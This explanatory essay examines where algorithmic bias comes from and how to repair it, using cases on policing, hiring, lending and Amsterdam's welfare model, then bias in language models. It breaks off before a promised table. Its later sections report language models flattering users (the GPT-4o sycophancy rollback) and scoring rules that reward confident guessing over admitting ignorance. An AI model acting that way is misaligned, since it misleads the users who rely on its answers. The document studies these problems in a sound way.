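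Human planners can create feedback too. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared prediction software with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. The software was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions, the feedback sent more officers to white neighbourhoods.

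According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders found in a real trial that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests in Los Angeles whether the software or human analysts chose the hotspots. This is good evidence that the software wasn't much worse than the analysts in the short term. But Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not measure whether patrols became more concentrated after long use.

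### Interviewing people to learn about them

An objective can also be designed to fill gaps in the records. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this with 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, so the company never learned how most of them would have done in an interview.

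The researchers built two models with the same target, whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. Both started with the same records from 2016 and 2017, then chose among applicants from January 2018 to April 2019. The first was an ordinary supervised model, which picks the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of hiring + 1.96 × B.

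B is larger for people whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 0.10, but B is 0.01 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Their scores are about 0.12 and 0.20, so the second gets the interview. The outcome then goes into the training data, which makes the bonus smaller for similar future applicants.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
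|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose people who were much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, but the supervised model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The models started with the same records and the same target, so the difference comes from the objective. The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised model, although this gap had disappeared by the end of the period.

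The supervised model learned from outcomes among people who got an interview, which can produce bias reversal, but only if a higher bar for interviews selects better candidates. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and interviewees chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. A higher bar for Black applicants would therefore have done little to make those who got interviews look better in the records.

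The hiring rates are estimates, because most people the models selected never had an interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman inferred their chances of being hired from similar applicants who did. This would be misleading if recruiters knew something important that the data lacked, but they saw little more than the researchers did, and the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters suggests that they did not use the extra information well. A bigger limitation is that "hired" records the company's own judgement. If its interviewers are biased, both models learn to select the applicants those interviewers prefer. The training data included job performance ratings for only 296 people, too few to build a reliable model of performance.

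When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, Black and Hispanic people still made up 14 percent of the applicants it chose. The model also doesn't guarantee any group a share of interviews. In simulations where the researchers raised the success rate of Black applicants, it adjusted sooner than the supervised model and selected more of them for interviews. When they lowered the success rate of minority applicants, it drastically cut the number it chose.

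## Choosing the repair that matches the cause

The exploration bonus in the hiring study supplied missing interview outcomes but could not correct the interviewers' bias. Other repairs have similar limits. Before starting one, an organisation should decide what result would show that it has failed.

| Diagnosed cause | Repair | What it cannot do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or under-represented people | Collect more cases from the group, or give its existing cases more weight | Correct wrong labels | The group's error stays level as cases are added |
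| Inaccurate records | Measure again with a better method, or estimate the error rates and adjust for them | Close a construct gap | A new random sample still needs more corrections in one group |
| Selective labels | Make some decisions at random and record the outcomes | Correct unfair judgements in those outcomes | The retrained model still does much worse on people chosen at random than on people it chose |
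| Construct gap | Replace the target, or combine several | Remove an error that all the available targets share | Groups with equal scores still differ on an independent measure |
| Wrong loss, task type or ranking rule | Change that part and rerun the selection on the same data | Make up for poor features or labels | The neglected goal does not improve |
| A real difference in need or risk | Change the service or the policy | Work through the model alone | The difference persists |

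Weighting existing data costs less than collecting more, but it adds no information. Fifty cases that each count ten times still have the quirks of a sample of 50. Replacing the target has the best large-scale evidence, which is the 84 percent fall in excess illness after the hospital software's label changed. The last row applies when the model's predictions are right. If one group defaults more often because its members lose their jobs more often, a lender could let borrowers pause their payments, which retraining the model would not achieve.

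### Lending to some people at random

*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy for selective labels, which comes from Kilbertus and colleagues. A bank gives every applicant some chance of a loan. In training, it divides the model's loss on each borrower by the chance that person had of getting the loan. A borrower who had a 5 percent chance counts 20 times, to stand in for the 19 similar people the bank refused.

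The remedy is expensive. Suppose the bank that refused 400 of its 1,000 applicants lends to 20 of those 400, chosen at random, and 10 default. If it gains 1,000 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 9,000 on each default, the experiment costs 80,000 dollars. The true default rate among the refused could still be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. If the bank made 100 random loans and half defaulted, the range would shrink to about 40 to 60 percent, but the cost would rise to 400,000 dollars.

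The large weights also make training unstable, so the same applicant may get different answers from one version of the model to the next. Rateike and colleagues reduce this problem by also learning from the features of refused applicants. In their tests, this made decisions steadier, fairer and more useful than the earlier method did. However, they assume that true potential is spread equally across groups, which the bank's data can't confirm. Some decisions are also too dangerous to make at random, such as whether to release a defendant with a history of violence.

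### More labels, aimed at the wrong group

In the census experiment by Li and colleagues, collecting more income labels widened the accuracy gap between men and women on the simulated construct, because about a third of men but only a tenth of women had high incomes. A model that predicted a low income for every woman would be correct for about 90 percent of women. The simulated construct gave women the same share of positive cases as men, so the same predictions, measured against that construct, would be correct for only about two-thirds of women.

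Li and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which case to label next, three of them designed to promote fairness. One of the three, adaptive sampling, takes extra cases from whichever group is getting less accurate predictions. When accuracy was measured against the income labels, that group was men, so a method meant to help the disadvantaged group could use its labeling budget on men instead.

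The income labels were also a poor guide for choosing between methods. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases the model is least sure about, looked the fairest of the five on those labels but was the least fair on the simulated construct. Someone relying on the labels might also have been tempted to stop after about 80 new ones, when the model seemed to find high earners equally well among men and women, even though the gap on the construct was still growing.

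The same reversal appeared in the experiment on 1,471 tweets. The model was more accurate on tweets in African American English than on other tweets when judged by the biased ratings, but less accurate on them when judged by more careful ratings. A team with money for 200 labels therefore has good reason to spend some of it checking a random sample of its existing labels.

### Why an extra feature can hurt

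Measuring more features is the remedy for noise. But *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that it can make predictions worse if the label is a proxy.

Suppose Gina and Harry have each been arrested four times for minor offences in the past five years. Police catch 80 percent of offences in Gina's neighbourhood and 40 percent in Harry's, so Gina has committed 5 offences and Harry 10. The average for people in the file is 10 offences in both neighbourhoods, and over the next five years everyone's offence count moves halfway towards that average. Gina will then commit 7.5 offences and Harry 10, but Gina will be arrested 6 times and Harry 4.

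A model that uses neighbourhood as an input correctly predicts more arrests for Gina than for Harry. A court that reads this as a prediction of crime will treat her as the greater risk, although she will offend less. If people like Gina and people like Harry are equally common, a model that doesn't use neighbourhood predicts 5 arrests for each. It is worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting offences, where its average squared error is 15.6 instead of 19.1.

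In general, let *p* be the prediction that uses the extra feature, and let X be the other features. Adding the feature changes the average squared error, measured against the construct of interest, by the average of

Var(*p* | X) − 2 Cov(*p*, Y∗ | X).

The first term measures how much the feature moves predictions among people who otherwise look alike. The second measures how much those movements follow the truth. In the example, the change is 1 − 2 × (−1.25) = 3.5. If the label were the construct, the covariance would equal the variance, and adding a feature could never do harm. This is also true on average when the label differs from the construct only by independent random noise.

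The paper's main theorem is that leaving the feature out is at least as good as including it whenever the covariance is zero or negative. If the prediction is linear in the feature, this happens when, with the other features held fixed, the feature is linked to the label and to the construct in opposite directions. The danger of including a feature is greatest for something like neighbourhood, which strongly affects a person's record but may barely affect their behaviour.

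Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They trained two models to predict rearrest from age and past arrests, and one model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions about how much the district affects crime. Which features to include depended on those assumptions. The arrest data alone can't settle that choice, because they don't show how the district is related to actual offending.

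Leaving out the neighbourhood only reduces the bias. If the court knew how often police catch offenders in each area, it would do better to keep the neighbourhood and use it to estimate offences from arrests.

### How a constraint can find the right rule

A fairness constraint can make a model more accurate when its training records are biased, despite the reputation of such constraints for trading accuracy for equality. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved this for equal true positive rates, also called equal opportunity.

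Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group have strong files while the other half have weak ones. In both groups, 90 percent of applicants with strong files would repay, compared with 10 percent of those with weak files. The best rule is to approve applicants with strong files in both groups. But the records wrongly list a random 60 percent of group B's repayments as defaults, so only 36 percent of B's applicants with strong files seem to repay.

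| Rule | Recorded mistakes, A | Recorded mistakes, B | Recorded repayers approved, A | Recorded repayers approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong files in A only | 100 | 200 | 90% | 0% |
| Approve strong files in both groups | 100 | 340 | 90% | 90% |
| Refuse everyone | 500 | 200 | 0% | 0% |

Without a constraint, the bank would choose the first rule, which has the fewest recorded mistakes. Equal opportunity forbids that rule because it approves 90 percent of A's recorded repayers and none of B's. The best remaining rule is the second, which is also the best in reality. The constraint works because losing repayments at random leaves fewer recorded repayers in B but doesn't change the share of them with strong files.

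The result depends on several conditions. If group B had three times as many applicants, refusing everyone would produce 1,100 recorded mistakes, fewer than the correct rule's 1,120, so the constrained bank would stop lending. If the clerks had lost 80 percent of the repayments by people with strong files and no other repayments, the correct rule would seem to approve only 64 percent of B's repayers and would violate the constraint. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate rule is itself fair and robust and that the bias stays within certain limits.

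### Equal selection rates and the wrong population

Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so it can help even when the labels are wrong. In the two-district example, if the city had to repair 200 buildings in each district, it would choose exactly the right ones, even if it still ranked them by complaints. This works because the districts need repairs equally and complaints rank the buildings within each district correctly.

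In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) work out when this kind of success is possible. They imagine a fair world in which both groups have the same share of positive outcomes, then distort the data in one of two ways. With label bias, some labels flip, with a probability that depends only on the person's group and true outcome. With selection bias, some cases are missing from the data, again with a probability that depends only on group and outcome.

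Flipping labels biases the data without changing who is in it, so the correct model still selects both groups equally often, and demographic parity pushes a model in the right direction. Parity can overshoot when cases have been removed, because removal changes who is in the data.

Suppose the bank's labels are accurate, but its data is missing 80 percent of the people in group B who repaid. That leaves 140 strong files and 460 weak ones in B. In this data, the correct rule, approving the strong files, would select 50 percent of A but only 23 percent of B. To equalise the rates without refusing more people in A, the bank would have to approve about a third of B's weak files as well. Among real applicants, it would then approve 67 percent of B and 50 percent of A.

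The remedy is to compare selection rates among the people who actually apply, which doesn't require knowing their outcomes. Favier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues, in which a model that measured the gap in selection rates on an unbiased, unlabeled sample performed well under both kinds of bias. In Favier and colleagues' own simulations, a method that trains the model to hide group membership was the best overall for label bias but did poorly with selection bias.

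All of this assumes the groups really are equal, which nobody can confirm from biased data. If district B had twice as many dangerous buildings as A, giving each district 200 repairs would be a mistake.

### When the constraint uses the faulty label

Equal opportunity requires a label to identify the people who deserve a positive decision, so the label's faults can carry over to it. Suppose the city calls a building urgent if it scores at least 3 on complaints. No building in district B scores that high, so a requirement to repair the same share of urgent buildings in each district would not help B.

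A constraint on the hospital's cost model would have had a similar problem. It could ensure that equal shares of high-cost Black and White patients got into the programme, but it would overlook sick patients whose care cost little. Demographic parity would admit more Black patients, but the model would still choose those with the highest predicted costs, who may not be the sickest. Switching to a better label, when one is available, helps with both problems.

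The faulty label also makes a fair division of repairs look worse than it is. When the city ranks buildings by complaints alone, the 400 it repairs have 1,400 complaints between them. If it has to divide the repairs equally, they have 1,360, which is about 3 percent worse by the city's own measure. But the number of defects repaired rises from 1,400 to 1,600, so the city is doing its job better.

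Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy always depends on which output someone chose to measure. This is right about losses in accuracy measured against a biased label. But a loss on a label that tracks the construct equally well for every group is still a real loss, and so is a higher cost to the hospital.

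Cofone also argues, too strongly, that the trade-off disappears for definitions such as equalized odds, which are themselves about accuracy. A model can satisfy equalized odds by making more mistakes about the group it used to predict well, and the equalized-odds version of the audit classifier found about a sixth as much unpaid tax as the unconstrained version.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model, but it chose a repair before establishing the cause of the bias. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) presents a joint investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

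When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first decision. It hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find more errors.

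Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

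The city tested the first version on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of its fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

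By the last measure, the model was harsher on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30 percent worse, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men also fared worse than women. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch people more often.

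The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labeled investigation-worthy, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch applicants. This may be because non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes, earlier caseworkers sent the wrong cases to investigators, or investigators judged the two groups differently, and each cause needs a different repair.

The city reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and did the reverse among the other cases. In the standard version of this method, each case gets the weight P(*y*)P(*a*)/P(*y*, *a*), where *y* is the label and *a* the group, so that label and group become unrelated. With groups of equal size and the rates above, an investigation-worthy non-Dutch applicant would count as 0.89 of a case and a Dutch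 one as 1.14. Favier and colleagues show that such weights undo a particular kind of selection bias, but the weights don't indicate which labels are wrong.

On the old applications, the repair seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. The model also disadvantaged full-time parents more than before, which the city had not checked.

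In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Some of the reversal could be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated them equally. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 percent, the gap would appear about one time in thirty.

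The excess of flags more likely came from the mix of training cases. More than half of them were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. If 7 percent is also the true share and the cases are otherwise alike, a score of 0.56, the city's threshold, means only about a 9 percent chance that a case is worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

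In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "the algorithm contained enormous bias". The project team wanted about one more year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The people involved disagreed about what had gone wrong. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university lab the city had consulted, pointed to historical bias in the past investigations. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, thought it had perhaps started with too complicated a system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thought the mistake was trying to judge people's future behaviour from past data. He had also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair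 to narrower groups, such as migrant women.

A council representing welfare recipients had objected to the model's purpose from the start. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of claimants.

The evidence best supports a combination of faults. The threshold was wrong for the population, the label depended on subjective judgements, and the training cases came from earlier suspicions. Reweighting could at most address the last of these. To tell the last two apart, the city could have had two investigators independently assess a random sample of applications, without knowing who had flagged them. Disagreement between them would have pointed to a problem with the label. If their mix of outcomes differed from that of the old investigations,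 that would have pointed to a problem with how cases were selected.

Stopping the pilot returned the decision to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this the hard part of stopping it. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

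Others would change the service itself. Hilde Weerts, interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A mistaken flag would then do much less harm, but the city would need new data, because its welfare files cover only people who applied.

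## Language models: bias from text and bias from rewards

Smart Check learned one task from 3,400 case files, and it was still hard to find out what had gone wrong. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns in several stages, each with its own data and objective, so a bias in its answers can come from any stage.

### How the training works

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but often follows instructions badly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. Preference training then trains the model on people's choices between two responses to the same request. Some developers add a final stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check, such as maths problems.

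For preference training, developers often build a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. It estimates the probability that a person would choose response A over response B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal and 88 percent if A's score is 2 points higher. The language model then generates many responses, and training makes those with high scores more likely.

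| Stage | Records | Possible data fault | Possible formulation fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text that people have written | Little text by speakers of some dialects | The likeliest next word may be false or prejudiced |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses by people or other models | Few examples of what some groups ask about | Developers count agreeable responses as good ones |
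| Preference training | People's choices between responses | Raters misread an unfamiliar dialect | Approval stands in for accuracy |
| Training with automatic checks | Problems with known answers | Mistakes in the answer key | A wrong guess costs nothing |

Preference ratings are hard to classify because they both record people's judgements and define success. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and a rater chooses the response that agrees with it. If the developer asked for the more accurate response, the rater made an error that a better-informed person could correct. If the developer asked which response the rater liked better, the rating is correct, and the problem is using approval as the target. The data look the same in both cases, so an investigator needs to see the raters' instructions.

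Similarly, adding raters from a neglected group both fills a gap in the data and changes whose preferences the model is trained to satisfy.

### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence of bias from text concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge recordings of people speaking different dialects. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in AAE and translated each into standard American English. They put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities a language model gave to various adjectives. They got similar results when they repeated the test with unrelated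 tweets in the two dialects.

They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and were more negative overall than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. But for prompts directly about African Americans, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant" and "passionate".

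The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the statement was in AAE and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7 percent of cases with AAE and 22.8 percent with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are evidence of prejudice but don't measure how much harm it does in practice.

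Newer models still show the prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, including Llama 4 Maverick. All 19 rated AAE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. The tone ratings may partly reflect conventions about formal writing, but 14 models also rated the writers as significantly less hireable and 11 as significantly less intelligent. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) ran a much smaller test, in which Claude Haiku chose "janitor" over "software engineer" for 14 of 15 AAE speakers and 8 of 15 standard English speakers. Two other small models showed weaker disparities or none.

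The size of the effect depends on the test. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten models to judge people as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates. On average, negative adjectives were about 17 percent more probable after a sentence in AAE than after its standard English version. This effect is small by the usual conventions, and only modestly larger than the differences the researchers found between a person who likes red and one who likes blue. The models also associated AAE speakers more strongly with some pairs of opposites, such as "dirty" and "clean" when judging roommates. The consistency of the effect is more convincing than its size, because all ten models associated AAE speakers with more negative adjectives when judging them as roommates.

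The gap can grow when a model compares people, as it might when ranking job applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. When DeepSeek-V3 saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, the differences between its ratings were about 52 percent larger on average than when it rated each version separately. An audit that tests one applicant at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in a ranking system.

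### Too little text, or the wrong target?

One possible cause is a shortage of text by AAE speakers. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), AAE makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in major training collections, and the filters developers use to clean these collections remove it disproportionately.

Abdullah and Orji found that the dialects their models predicted worst were also the ones the models associated most with negative adjectives. The correlation was 0.92, but it rests on only four varieties of English, two of them Nigerian, and one of the four is standard English, whose penalty is zero by definition. With so few points, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Hofmann and colleagues found evidence against poor prediction as the explanation for the prejudice. Larger models predicted African American English text better than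 smaller ones did, but showed more covert prejudice.

The prejudice may instead come from what other people write about AAE speakers or when imitating them. Hofmann and colleagues point to "Mock Ebonics", in which people parody the dialect online. Such text accurately records what people wrote, and a model that predicts text perfectly will reproduce it. The shortage of AAE text is historical-data bias, but a developer who wants fair descriptions of people also has a construct gap, because the most likely next word may not be fair. Collecting more AAE text would ease the shortage but not remove the parodies.

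### Why preference training changed what models say about race

GPT-3 had no training on human feedback, and its successor GPT-3.5 did. Hofmann and colleagues compared how favourable their top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Quotes a speaker of AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large, but the second is so small that chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.6). Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people recognize open racism, so developers filter it out of the text and raters mark it down, while hardly anyone checks for prejudice against a dialect.

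The mathematics of preference training shows how this can happen. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for its ideal result. If a base model gives response *y* to request *x* with probability π_base(*y*|*x*), the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

π_base(*y*|*x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)),

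where β sets how strongly the reward counts. The odds between two responses are therefore the base model's odds multiplied by e^(β(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Suppose a base model is twice as likely to describe African Americans as "aggressive" than as "passionate". Raters strongly object to the first answer, so β(*r*₁ − *r*₂) is −4, and the odds of "aggressive" over "passionate" fall from 2 to about 0.04. Now suppose the model guesses the job of someone who wrote a tweet in AAE, and is twice as likely to answer "cook" as "professor". Neither answer is offensive, so raters give both the same reward, and the odds stay at 2. A rater could see the prejudice only by comparing this answer with the answer for the same tweet in standard English, but raters normally see just one version.

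This account is idealised, since real training only approximates the formula and can affect answers that nobody rated. The lesson about open prejudice may also be narrow. When Kondapally and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini which dialect each tweet was in, the differences in the models' side-by-side ratings grew. This doesn't directly contradict Hofmann and colleagues, because naming a dialect is not the same as asking about a race, but it does suggest that models learned to avoid insulting answers to certain questions more than they learned to treat people alike.

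An obvious fix is to include both versions of a tweet in the training objective. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the same ratings it had given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap between the two versions for about half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it compared them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The training had used separate ratings, and its benefits did not reliably carry over to comparisons.

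### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Unlike dialect prejudice, it seems at first to come mainly from the reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined a public set of human preferences that Anthropic had used to train helpful assistants. The researchers described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as whether one matched the user's beliefs better, and used them to predict which response people had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3 percent of new pairs, which made them about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs.

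OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began rolling it back three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing how much each reward counts can be enough to favor flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for half,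 the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The ratings are the same in both cases, so checking them for errors would not reveal the cause.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. This test could not expose the fault, because it also measured approval. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement on the problem, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A social media feed that ranks posts by engagement has a similar fault.

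The GPT-4o case is good evidence that the wrong reward can make sycophancy worse, although OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. It doesn't show that sycophancy usually begins in preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether it does, using three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. In one test, users described their background and opinions, then asked the model which side of an argument it supported. The table shows how often the model took the user's side, where 50 percent would be neutral.

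| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

This kind of sycophancy also creates a difference between groups, because people with different politics get different answers to the same question. Most of it was present before preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase in sycophancy came afterwards, from training with automatic checks, which don't depend on anyone's approval.

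Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models abandoned correct answers when users objected, and whether they flattered people who asked for personal advice. Across the three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, which gave the models more chances to learn the habit.

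Developers cannot conclude that rewards hardly matter, because the three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already had preference training. The larger models may have learned to please raters and then generated agreeable examples that were used to train the smaller ones. If so, bias from the larger models' rewards would have reached the smaller models through their training data. Yang and colleagues could not test this, because the developers of the larger models do not disclose how they trained them.

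*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives another reason why preference training may have mixed effects. It reanalysed three preference datasets and found that people chose the more validating response somewhat more often on average, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Penalising all agreement would therefore make a model worse at telling people when they are right, so a better reward would depend on whether the user's claim is true.

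### Rewarding guesses

A poor scoring rule can also encourage a model to state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both pretraining and the way developers test finished models.

In pretraining, hallucinations can arise even if every sentence in the text is true. People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it has rarely or never seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false answers about at least 20 percent of birthdays. This assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text, as they usually do after pretraining. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

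Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

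They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and stating the threshold *t* in the instructions. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and "I don't know" is better.

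The penalty can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose two models both answer the first 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 4 right. Under the usual rule, the guessing model scores 64 and the other scores 60. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the guessing model loses 108 points for its 36 errors and scores −44, while the other still scores 60. A company that chooses between versions of a model by the usual score would release the one that guesses.

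This argument shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much any company's training depends on such scores. The argument appeared in Nature the following year as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

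Hallucination can become a bias between groups if people have written less about some groups than others. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right about the history of group A and a 40 percent chance for group B. If it answers every question, it will be wrong about B six times as often as about A. With *t* set at 0.75, it should answer questions about A and decline those about B. The new scoring rule prevents the falsehoods about B, but people who ask about B still learn nothing until the model has better sources.

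### Changing the base model or the reward

To find out whether a bias comes from the reward or from earlier training, a developer can train copies of one base model with different rewards, then repeat the exercise with another base model. In this invented example, the figures show how often each finished model agrees with a false claim:

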